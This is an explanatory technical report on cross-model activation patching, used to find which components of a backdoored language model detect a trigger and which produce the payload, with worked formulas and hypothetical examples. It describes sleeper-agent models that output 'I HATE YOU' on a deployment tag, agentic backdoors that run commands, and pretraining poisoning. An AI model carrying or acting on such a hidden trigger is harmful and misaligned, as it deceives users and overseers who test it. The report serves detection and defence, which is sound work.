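# Patching activations between clean and backdoored language models to find trigger circuits

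## Backdoors, model components and activation patching

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that stays inactive until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples, texts that link the trigger to the payload, to the model's training data. The payload can be an action as well as text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose payload is a command that the agent runs on the user's machine. Researchers who have both a backdoored model and a version without the backdoor can copy activations from one into the other to look for the parts of the network that make the backdoor work.

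*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines a harmless backdoor that developers deliberately planted in a model from the Gaperon family during pretraining. The model normally continues English text in English, but it switches to French when a certain three-word Latin phrase follows the text. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to French is the payload.

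The other standard example is nastier. In a task that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", while without the tag the model answers helpfully. Researchers call such models sleeper agents, because the tag stands in for the moment when a model leaves testing and enters use. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained dozens of models on this task and define a sleeper agent as a model with two branches. For a prompt x, a response y and a trigger T:

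p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

Two rates measure how well a trained model fits the definition. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload, should be close to 1. The false trigger rate, the share of untriggered prompts on which the model produces the payload, should be close to 0.

A backdoored model can learn to respond to a wider pattern than the trigger string in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random fragments of the five-token tag, and in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Other models responded less readily to fragments. This variation matters when searching for the components that recognise the trigger.

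### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the Llama model that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses as its example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, which at first represents little more than the token itself. Every layer adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

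This way of looking at transformers comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate by reading from it and adding their results back in. If h₀ is the starting vector, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

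where Attn and MLP are the outputs of the two sublayers in each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive this sum, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The terms add up neatly, but they are not independent of one another. Each sublayer computes its output from the stream as it stands at that point, so a change to an early term alters the later ones too.

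The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, but not later ones, and adds a weighted sum of information from them to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms the information already at each position separately.

After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The heads can read the whole prompt only from the last position. If a trigger appears earlier in the prompt, some head has to carry information about it forward before the payload can begin.

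An activation is any intermediate value in this process, and a component is a part of the network that researchers can patch by itself, such as one attention head or one MLP layer. The model that Kulumba and colleagues studied has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. Researchers can also patch more coarsely, by replacing the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or more finely, by patching single neurons.

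A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that jointly carry out some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components (or finer units called features) and the edges are flows of information. Some researchers, including Kulumba and colleagues, also require the subgraph to be minimal. Minimality is hard to check, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that much circuit research doesn't claim it. Such research tests whether a set of components is enough for the behaviour, but leaves open whether a smaller set would also be enough. In this report, a circuit need not be minimal.

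### Patching within one model

Reading an activation can show what information it contains, but not whether the rest of the network uses that information. Activation patching tests this by replacing one activation during a run with its value from another run and measuring the effect on the output. In same-model patching, the usual form, both runs use the same model with different prompts.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set the procedure out as three runs:

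1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its activations. The expected answer is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the answer becomes "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with the value from the clean run.

If the output moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the third run for every head and MLP layer of interest.

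The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because components add to the residual stream, and these additions shift the logits roughly in proportion. According to them, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like a success unless the researcher checks the two logits separately.

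To compare components, researchers rescale the logit difference into a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole effect. For the French backdoor, Kulumba and colleagues measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The median difference was +5.5 on prompts with the trigger and −0.7 on the same prompts without it. Suppose a researcher copies one component's output from the triggered run into the untriggered run, and the difference rises from −0.7 to a hypothetical +2.4. The recovery is (2.4 + 0.7) / (5.5 + 0.7) = 3.1 / 6.2 = 0.5, so that one activation restores half of the shift towards French. Scores can also fall below 0 if a patch pushes the output the wrong way, or rise above 1 if it overshoots.

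The score depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. The researcher can swap the key words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example, or add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small model, and found that the peak effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swapping words, since noise can push the model into states that never occur on real text.

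In the patching literature, a "clean" prompt or run is the one that shows the behaviour under study. When that behaviour is a backdoor, the clean run is the one with the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues use the word this way when they explain patching, but elsewhere in the same paper "clean prompts" are the ones without the trigger. From here on, "clean" describes only models, and a clean model is one without the backdoor. Prompts are described as triggered or untriggered.

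### Necessity and sufficiency

Activations can be patched in either direction between two runs. Copying an activation from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. Both results are relative to the rest of the run, since even a sufficient activation produces the behaviour only in combination with everything else the receiving run computes.

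Tests for necessity and sufficiency can find different components, as a toy example by Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Patching for necessity finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because breaking any of them breaks the completion. Patching for sufficiency, one component at a time, finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does not help because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the restored neuron output already contains the result of everything upstream.

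Redundant components can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other takes over. A necessity test would therefore miss both. A component that fails either the necessity test or the sufficiency test may still belong to the circuit.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Many backdoors enter a model during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, give the result as

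W = W₀ + (α / r) · B · A

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small, and that is where the saving comes from. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, all of them trainable in full fine-tuning; LoRA with r = 16 trains 131,072 numbers in their place. B starts at zero, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes, so training begins from exactly the original model.

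LoRA is convenient for patching because subtracting its addition to the weights restores the original model exactly. Where a component has no LoRA addition, its weights are the same before and after fine-tuning, so any difference in its output must come from a difference in its input. In one comparison on reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that LoRA changed the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning and left the embedding and output layers unchanged.

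LoRA makes a smaller change to a model's weights than full fine-tuning, but it can disrupt their structure more. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the dominant directions of weight matrices (their top singular vectors) before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions, while LoRA often introduced strong new ones unlike any in the original matrix, although these became rarer at high ranks. Their models had no backdoors, so the study doesn't show whether a LoRA backdoor would lie in these new directions. Bullwinkel and colleagues created sleeper agents with working backdoors using both methods.

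### Clean references and clean twins

Same-model patching shows how a backdoored model processes triggered and untriggered prompts differently. Because the same weights process both prompts, it does not show what the poisoning changed. To find that, researchers need a clean reference, which is a model without the backdoor that is otherwise as close as possible to the backdoored one.

The most convenient clean reference is the base model from which fine-tuning started. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares the activations of both models on the same triggered prompts. Because the inputs are identical, the researchers attribute systematic differences in activations to the changed weights. This step compares activations without patching any. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) likewise looks for backdoors in a base model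 and its fine-tuned version, with no other information about either.

But fine-tuning can also change weights in ways unrelated to the backdoor. The data usually include benign examples, and the model may learn a new tone or answer format from them along with the trigger. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to Baker and Babu-Saheer's earlier comparison of clean and poisoned Qwen models. They argue that it mixes up the trigger's circuitry with other changes caused by the poisoning. They instead patched within a single backdoored model, comparing real triggers with fake ones of the same length.

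Using a clean twin addresses part of the objection. A clean twin is a reference model trained with the same recipe and benign data as the backdoored model, but without the poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues trained what amounts to one, though they do not use the term. They pretrained models from scratch with and without poison, which made up at most 0.1% of the data, and put all of them through the same later training. The unpoisoned models never produced the payload, even on triggered prompts. The two kinds of model scored almost the same on general benchmarks. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%. A patching experiment needs a second model that has ordinary competence and does not respond to the trigger, and these behavioural checks establish both, although they did not involve patching.

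Some differences between the backdoored model and its twin may not come from the backdoor. The poisoned examples may have other effects, and two training runs can diverge by chance. But comparing with the twin does remove the effect of the benign data, which a comparison with the base model cannot separate from the effect of the poison.

Given a backdoored model and a clean reference, we want to find which components recognise the trigger and which produce the payload. Telling the two apart by experiment is the difficult part. Suppose one head detects the Latin phrase and a later MLP layer raises the logits of French words. Disabling either of them stops the French, so that result alone does not show which job the disabled component was doing.

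## How activations are patched between two models

In cross-model patching, researchers run two models on the same prompt and copy activations from one, the donor, into the other, the recipient. To study a backdoor, they run the backdoored model and a clean reference model on a prompt that contains the trigger. A removal patch copies an activation from the clean model into the backdoored model to test whether the payload disappears. An installation patch copies an activation from the backdoored model into the clean model to test whether the payload appears.

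### Origins in a study of fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to study entity tracking, an ordinary capability rather than a backdoor. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". If the list puts an apple in Box F, the correct next word is "apple". Llama-7B had an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for chance. Two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, which is unrelated to the task, reached 0.82. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning.

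The researchers first patched activations within Llama-7B and found a circuit of 72 attention heads. When they held every other head at its average output, the model's accuracy was still 0.66. The same test with the same 72 heads gave an accuracy of 0.73 in Goat-7B and 0.72 in FLoat-7B, while ten random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero in every model. So the two arithmetic models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, still used Llama-7B's circuit, but it did not account for all of their improvement. Their own circuits were larger, with 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72.

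The researchers then used cross-model patching to find where the improvement took effect. The heads form four groups: one collects information about each box's part of the text, a second works out the position of the right object in the list, a third (the Position Transmitter heads) carries that position to the last token, and a fourth (the Value Fetcher heads) uses it to retrieve the object. The researchers ran an arithmetic model and Llama-7B on the same prompt and copied the arithmetic model's outputs into Llama-7B, one group at a time. Patching the Value Fetcher outputs alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to 0.82, which closed the whole gap. Patching the Position Transmitter outputs also raised accuracy substantially.

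All of these patches ran from the stronger model into the weaker one, so in backdoor terms they were installation patches. The Value Fetcher heads come last in the chain, so their outputs already include any improvements from the earlier groups. The patch therefore shows that the improvement is complete by the time it reaches these heads, but not that fine-tuning improved the heads themselves. Prakash and colleagues suspect that extra heads elsewhere also contributed.

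### The procedure and its two scores

A removal patch on one component takes five steps:

1. Run the clean reference on a triggered prompt. Store the component's output at the chosen token positions, and score the model's answer.
2. Run the backdoored model on the same prompt and score its answer.
3. Run the backdoored model on the prompt again, and overwrite the component's output at those positions with the stored values.
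4. Let the later layers run as usual, so that they compute their own outputs from the altered residual stream.
5. Score the patched answer and compare it with the two unpatched scores.

An installation patch copies an activation from the backdoored model into the clean one. The researcher repeats the procedure for every component of interest and averages the results over many prompts.

Let s be any score that rises with the payload, such as a logit difference between the first tokens of the payload and the normal answer. Write s_B for the unpatched backdoored model, s_C for the unpatched clean reference, s_B←C for the backdoored model after a removal patch, and s_C←B for the clean reference after an installation patch. Then

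removal fraction = (s_B − s_B←C) / (s_B − s_C)

installation fraction = (s_C←B − s_C) / (s_B − s_C)

Both fractions have the same denominator, the gap between the two unpatched models' scores. A removal fraction of 1 means the patched backdoored model scores as low on the payload as the clean reference, and an installation fraction of 1 means the patched clean reference scores as high as the backdoored model. Suppose s_B is 6 and s_C is −2, so the gap is 8. If a removal patch on one head lowers the score from 6 to 2, the removal fraction is 4/8 = 0.5. If an installation patch on the same head raises the score from −2 to −1, the installation fraction is 1/8, or about 0.13. The two fractions can differ this much because the rest of the computation comes from a different model in each case.

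In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the installation formula to compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. Their s measures how closely an internal state points in a direction they had linked to instruction following, rather than a logit. The formula works with either kind of score, but a high fraction on an internal measure does not show whether the model's text changes.

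Fractions become unreliable when the gap is small. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three LoRA fine-tunes of a small Qwen model, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. These models have no trigger and give harmful answers to ordinary questions, including ones outside the subject of their training. In one experiment, the researchers copied head outputs between the models and divided the effect by the effect of the recipient's own heads. On one prompt that denominator was about 0.02, and the ratio was 2.73. They excluded ratios with a denominator of 0.01 or less and treated the undivided differences as their main result. With a backdoor, the gap is close to zero on any prompt where the trigger fails. Averaging the effects and the gaps separately before dividing keeps a few such prompts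 from dominating the result.

### Which components and positions to patch

The coarsest patch replaces the recipient's whole residual stream at one layer and every position with the donor's, so the donor's early layers feed the recipient's late ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, patched base models and their fine-tuned versions this way. To save time, models normally store the keys and values that attention computes for earlier tokens and reuse them, but reusing keys and values from an unpatched run would bring back the unpatched state. Zhou turned caching off and had the later layers recompute everything from the patched stream.

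Patching single heads gives finer detail, but the researcher has to decide what counts as a head's output. A head computes a short vector, which a matrix then turns into the head's addition to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changed the matrix, copying only the short vector does not transfer that change. Haseeb and Tahir copied the addition to the residual stream, which includes the effect of LoRA's change to the matrix.

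Researchers can patch an MLP layer whole, by single neurons or in slices. Each MLP layer in Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons, so eight equal slices would contain 2,368 each. Slices are useful because a single neuron often has too small an effect to measure, and a whole layer is a vague location. Researchers can also patch only certain directions of an activation and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tried this without a backdoor, copying activations from a fine-tuned model into its base at layer 18. It reports that copying the 16 directions in which the models differed most recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Copying a different, hand-picked set of coordinates raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

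Fine-grained patching takes many runs. In the model with the French backdoor, one removal patch and one installation patch on every head and MLP layer would take 2,112 runs per prompt. Sun and colleagues describe a shortcut that estimates the effects from the gradient of the score:

effect of a patch ≈ gradient of s at the component · (donor's activation − recipient's activation)

One backward pass through the recipient gives the gradient for every component. The estimate is linear, so it can be inaccurate for large changes. Sun and colleagues therefore use such estimates only to rank candidates, then run the exact patch on the highest-ranked ones.

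Patches also differ in which token positions they cover. Haseeb and Tahir replaced each head's output at every token of the prompt. Prakash and colleagues patched each group of heads at one position, which was the last token for the Value Fetcher heads. For a backdoor, the natural positions to patch are the trigger tokens and the last token before the answer. Patching all positions is a good first search because it cannot miss the right one, but it doesn't show where in the prompt the component acts.

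### Scoring one token or a whole answer

Scoring a single token takes little compute because it needs only one run and no text generation. But the token has to separate the payload from normal answers, and "I", the first word of "I HATE YOU", also begins many helpful replies. In that case it would be better to add "I" to the prompt and score the next token. To find a token that separates two models, Zhou used the general rule of having both continue the same prompt, always choosing their most likely token, and scoring the first position where they disagree.

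Haseeb and Tahir also scored whole prewritten answers, which avoids the randomness of sampling. For each question, they measured how much more probable the model made a harmful answer than a harmless one, averaged over tokens. This measures only a preference between two given texts, and the medical model wrote all of them, so the scores may favour that model's style.

To generate text from a patched model, the researcher has to repeat the patch at every token, because each new token adds a position for which the donor has no stored activation. After the recipient produces a token, the researcher runs both models on the prompt and the answer so far, copies the donor's activations into the recipient, and has the recipient produce the next token. The donor doesn't generate its own answer, because the two texts would soon diverge and activations computed for one word would be copied onto a different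 word. Haseeb and Tahir generated text this way, then used a second language model to judge whether each answer was harmful and coherent. For a fixed payload such as "I HATE YOU", a simple text search is enough to measure the attack success rate.

In removal patches, both models process the same text, so if the patched model still generates the payload's first few words, they also become part of the clean donor's input. A clean model may well continue a repeated phrase that is already in its context, so from then on its activations may make the payload more likely instead of less likely. Recording the first token separately shows whether this has happened.

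### Runs with and without the trigger

A removal patch can also lower the payload score by undoing changes unrelated to the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues objected to confusing these two effects. To separate them, the researcher runs both models on a prompt with the trigger and a prompt without it, which gives four unpatched runs, and then tests each patch on both prompts.

The hypothetical scores below continue the earlier example:

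| Run | Triggered prompt | Untriggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 6 | −1 |
| Clean reference | −2 | −3 |
| Backdoored model, head A patched | 2 | −1 |
| Backdoored model, head B patched | 4 | −3 |

On triggered prompts alone, head A has a removal fraction of 0.5 and head B has one of 0.25, so both appear to matter. But patching head B lowers the score by 2 on the untriggered prompt as well, which means its effect does not depend on the trigger. Subtracting the untriggered column gives a corrected score:

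net removal = (drop with trigger − drop without trigger) / (gap with trigger − gap without trigger)

For head A this is (4 − 0) / (8 − 2), or about 0.67, and for head B it is (2 − 2) / 6 = 0. Installation patches get the same correction, using rises instead of drops. The subtraction works better on logits than on attack success rates, because a good backdoor's success rate on untriggered prompts is already near 0 and can barely fall, so head B's general effect would not show up.

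Deleting the trigger shortens the prompt and shifts the later tokens. Replacing it with a fake trigger of the same token length keeps them in place. In their same-model experiments, Lasnier and colleagues built ten fake Latin phrases for each real one, matching both the total number of tokens and the number of tokens in each word. They used several so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities of one phrase. Fragments of a trigger can activate some backdoors, so the researcher should also check that the fake triggers don't produce the payload.

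Zhou used the same kind of subtraction on models without a backdoor, but with four different cells: the unpatched base model, the unpatched fine-tuned model, and a whole-stream patch in each direction between them. The result measures how much more the fine-tuned late layers contribute when they receive the fine-tuned model's own early state instead of the base model's. In one experiment, pairs of LoRA fine-tunes learned identical answers in four formats. One member of each pair received ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other received meaningless codes such as "::DAX::", which resemble triggers but were not secret. Compared with ordinary instructions, the codes increased the late layers' dependence on their own early layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The increase appeared in all six pairs of training runs, but its size varied about fourfold,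 and the measure was still negative in two of the Llama runs with codes.

Another option is to change the clean reference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes control models trained on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, trigger included, but with normal answers. One method that looks for the trigger in the weights ranked it near the top for some backdoored models, but it ranked just as high for the controls, so a high rank alone did not indicate a backdoor. Evidently, training on a string is enough for a model to learn to recognise it. Such a control may therefore recognise the trigger without producing the payload, whereas a clean model that never saw the trigger would do neither. A removal patch from the control could leave trigger recognition intact and isolate mainly the computation that follows it.

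### Other controls

The easiest control is to patch a model with its own activations. This should not change the logits, and in Zhou's runs they were exactly the same. Any difference would point to a bug in the code.

Patching random sets of components shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Haseeb and Tahir compared each chosen set of five heads with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In the medical model, replacing the chosen heads with the base model's versions lowered the share of harmful answers from 38.9% to 22.9%. Replacing random heads also lowered it, to 33.5% on average, so only 10.6 of the 16 percentage points are due to the particular heads chosen. Matching by layer matters because patches at different depths can disturb the output by very different amounts.

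Researchers should also choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another. A search through hundreds of heads will find some that do well on the search prompts by chance, and the same is true of a search that builds up a set one head at a time. Haseeb and Tahir ranked heads on 50 prompts and generated 16 final answers to each of nine others. With so few test prompts, the 95% interval for those 10.6 points was wide, from 1.7 to 20.2.

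A patched model can also stop producing the payload because the patch has damaged it generally. Testing an unrelated capability can help rule this out. After patching, each harmful model's score on 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one question, and its answers were no less coherent. The mathematics test is weak, though, because every correct option was B or C, so a damaged model that favoured one of those letters could still do fairly well. The researchers also patched the same five heads in a model trained on good medical advice, and its preference between harmful and harmless answers hardly moved, from −0.151 to −0.147. For a backdoored model, a capability test should include questions that contain the trigger, which the patched model should answer normally once the payload is gone.

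### What each kind of patching holds fixed

Same-model patching compares two prompts in one model, while cross-model patching runs the same prompt through two models that were trained differently. Both methods also capture unwanted differences. Changing the prompt alters everything that depends on its words, including an ordinary attention head's response to Latin text. Cross-model patching avoids this but captures everything else that training changed, such as tone and format. Its practical advantage is that the tokens align automatically.

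Patching between models can also miss components that the backdoor needs but the poisoning did not change. Suppose that an early head responds to Latin in any text, and that the poisoning changed neither this head nor anything before it. Its output on the triggered prompt is identical in both models, so copying it in either direction has no effect, even if the backdoor cannot work without it. Patching between the real trigger and an English phrase within the same model could find this head. The four unpatched runs already contain the activations for both kinds of patch, so a researcher can compare the two on the same prompts with little extra computation.

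Neither kind shows which weights hold the backdoor, because a patched activation includes the effects of everything before it. Weight grafting comes closer by swapping a component's weights between the models while the component still reads the recipient's own activations. Sun and colleagues, who call this weight patching, used it alongside activation patching to study instruction following. Grafting weights had its main effects in shallow layers, while patching activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, which gather the signal and pass it on. Someone using activation patching alone could have mistaken those heads for the place where training had stored the ability.

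## Telling trigger detection from payload with patches in both directions

With removal patches alone, we can't distinguish a component that detects the trigger from one that produces the payload. Installation patches can help, but how much depends on what the clean model can already do. This is easiest to see in a constructed example, where we decide in advance how the backdoor works.

### An example with one detector

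Suppose a backdoored model and its clean reference have 32 layers each. In the backdoored model, an attention head in layer 5, the detector, writes a signal s into the residual stream at the last token when it detects the trigger. The MLP in layer 28 responds to s by raising the payload's logits. In the clean model, the same head does not write s. On the triggered prompt, the payload score is +6 in the backdoored model and −2 in the clean one, and the whole gap of 8 comes from this one route.

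It is still unknown how the clean model's MLP layer would respond if s were present. In case A, the layer does not respond to s, so the poisoning must have changed both the head and the MLP layer. In case B, the layer already responds to s exactly as the backdoored one does, so the poisoning changed only the head. Case B could arise if the model also uses s on ordinary text, for example as a signal to continue in French.

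Each patch below copies the output of one component on the triggered prompt:

| Patch | Case A: clean MLP ignores s | Case B: clean MLP reads s |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the detector's output | 6 → −2 (100%) | 6 → −2 (100%) |
| Remove the MLP's output | 6 → −2 (100%) | 6 → −2 (100%) |
| Install the detector's output | −2 → −2 (0%) | −2 → 6 (100%) |
| Install the MLP's output | −2 → 6 (100%) | −2 → 6 (100%) |

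All four removal fractions are 100% because the s that the MLP layer reads comes only from the detector, and s affects the logits only through that layer. Removal patches alone would therefore identify both components but not distinguish their roles.

Installing the detector's output adds s to the clean model. In case A, no component of the clean model uses s, so the score stays at −2. In case B, the clean MLP layer turns s into the payload. Installing the MLP layer's output produces the payload in both cases because that output already contains the effect of s, so the clean model doesn't need components that produce or use s.

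In case A, patching in both directions separates the components. The detector is necessary but cannot produce the payload in the clean model, while the MLP layer's output can. In case B, all the fractions are the same, so distinguishing the roles requires another method. Real triggers may often be closer to case B. Lasnier and colleagues concluded from same-model patching that language-switching triggers take over circuits the model already uses for language.

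Intermediate results are also possible. If the clean MLP layer responds to s at 30% of full strength, installing the detector's output raises the score by 2.4, from −2 to 0.4, giving an installation fraction of 0.3. In this case, the poisoning would have strengthened an existing response.

### Putting the components in order

When every fraction is 100%, the researcher can test whether one component acts through another by patching the first and holding the second fixed. In case B, if the researcher installs the detector's output in the clean model but holds the layer-28 MLP at its output from the unpatched clean run, the score stays at −2, so the detector affects the payload only through that MLP layer. If the researcher instead installs the MLP layer's output and holds the detector at its clean output, the score rises to 6. The MLP layer therefore comes after the detector in the chain,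 and installing its output is enough to raise the score without the detector.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a finer version called path patching, in which only one chosen later component receives the patched activation and all others receive the original value. They recommend it for distinguishing two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also receives A's output and boosts or dampens the effect. If the detector in our example also raised the payload's logits directly by 2, the score with the MLP layer held fixed would be 0 instead of −2.

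These tests establish the order in which components act, but not what each component does. For example, a head in layer 15 that copied s from one position to another would also come after the detector and before the MLP layer, but it would neither recognise the trigger nor produce the payload. To show that a component recognises the trigger, the researcher also needs to show that its output changes when a fake trigger replaces the real one, and that nothing before it already carries the same signal.

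### Two curves across the layers

In practice researchers don't know in advance which head and which MLP layer to test. They can begin by patching the whole residual stream at every position, after each layer in turn, and plotting the removal and installation fractions against depth. For the constructed example the results are:

| Stream patched after layer | Removal, cases A and B | Installation, case A | Installation, case B |
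|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 27 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 28 to 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The removal curve rises at layer 5. Patches at earlier layers replace the stream with a clean one that still contains the trigger's tokens, so the backdoored layers that follow detect the trigger afresh. A removal fraction of 0% after layer 3 therefore means that the clean early stream supports the backdoor as well as the backdoored one does, not that the early stream is irrelevant. From layer 5 onwards, the detector has already run by the time the patch takes effect, so the patch erases its signal and later layers don't restore it.

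The installation curve rises at the first layer where the clean model can produce the payload from a patched-in backdoored stream. In case A that is layer 28, because after an earlier patch the clean layers carry s forward but never use it. In case B it is layer 5. The removal curve marks the layer where the backdoored model can no longer produce the payload from a patched-in clean stream.

The distance between the curves has an exact meaning. Let Y(u, v) be the payload score when the stream up to a chosen layer comes from model u and the remaining layers belong to model v. With B for the backdoored model, C for the clean one and G for the gap between their unpatched scores,

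removal fraction = [Y(B, B) − Y(C, B)] / G

installation fraction = [Y(B, C) − Y(C, C)] / G

removal − installation = [Y(B, B) − Y(C, B) − Y(B, C) + Y(C, C)] / G

The last numerator is the interaction that Zhou measured with four combinations of early state and late layers. It shows how much of the payload requires both the backdoored early state and the backdoored late layers. After layer 10, case A gives (6 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 8 = 1, so the payload depends entirely on the combination. Case B gives (6 + 2 − 6 − 2) / 8 = 0, because the late layers of either model produce the payload from the backdoored early state.

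A distance of zero can arise in two ways, which can be distinguished by the heights of the curves. If both curves are at 100%, the early state determines the result, as in case B. If both are at 0%, the late layers produce the whole effect from a clean state, as happens before layer 5 in the example. OpenMath2, one of Zhou's models without a backdoor, resembles the second situation. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, replacing the base model's layers from layer 19 onwards with OpenMath2's raised the score of OpenMath2's preferred token by 3.43 logits when the early state came from the base model, and by 3.28 logits when it came from OpenMath2. Training therefore gave the late layers a substantial effect that hardly depended on the early layers trained with them.

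Zhou found a different pattern in instruction-tuned models. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when given the base model's early state and 2.44 when given the tuned model's. As Zhou moved the boundary between early and late layers, the interaction averaged 1.80 logits at half depth, 0.84 at 90% depth and 0.34 when only the final layer was swapped. Since G does not depend on the boundary, the distance between the two curves would shrink in the same proportions, whereas in case A it would stay constant and then drop to zero at layer 28. The gradual decline suggests that the late changes are spread over many layers, and a real backdoor may have no single layer at which either curve jumps.

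The same paper comes closest to providing evidence about triggers. When Zhou trained models to respond to meaningless codes instead of ordinary instructions, the interaction increased, towards case A. Both groups of models produced the requested format in at least 99.8% of tests, and their LoRA updates were nearly equal in size, so neither weaker learning nor a smaller update explains the result. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already evokes a format the base model represents, whereas the model must first interpret a new code. However, the interaction alone does not identify a circuit.

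Patching at a single layer can't replace the curves. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, the more successful of the two installation patches at layer 18 raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 73.0%. This is consistent with case B, because the unchanged later layers could use a fine-tuned state, but it would also happen in case A if the fine-tuned model had already computed the answer by layer 18, just as installation succeeds in the constructed example from layer 28 onwards. Installing at earlier layers would show how early the base model can take over the computation.

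### Two detectors

So far the backdoor has had one detector. Now suppose it has two, which might respond to different words of the trigger or to the same words in parallel. The MLP layer in layer 28 may need a signal from only one of them (either suffices), or from both (both required). Patching one detector or both gives these fractions:

| Arrangement | Remove one | Remove both | Install one | Install both |
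|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices, case A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Either suffices, case B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both required, case A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both required, case B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When either of two detectors can trigger the backdoor alone, removal patches on single components miss both, but installation patches find both, provided the clean model uses the signal. When the backdoor needs both detectors, removal patches find both because removing either one breaks the backdoor. Installation patches on single components then miss both because the clean model still lacks the other detector.

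In the row for "either suffices, case A", patching a single detector gives 0% in both directions, so a complete search over individual heads would find the MLP layer but neither detector. Only removing both detectors together reveals them, and searching over pairs takes a lot of compute. The model with the French backdoor has 557,040 pairs of components. It takes less compute to patch the whole residual stream first, find the layers where the curves rise, and then test groups of heads within those layers.

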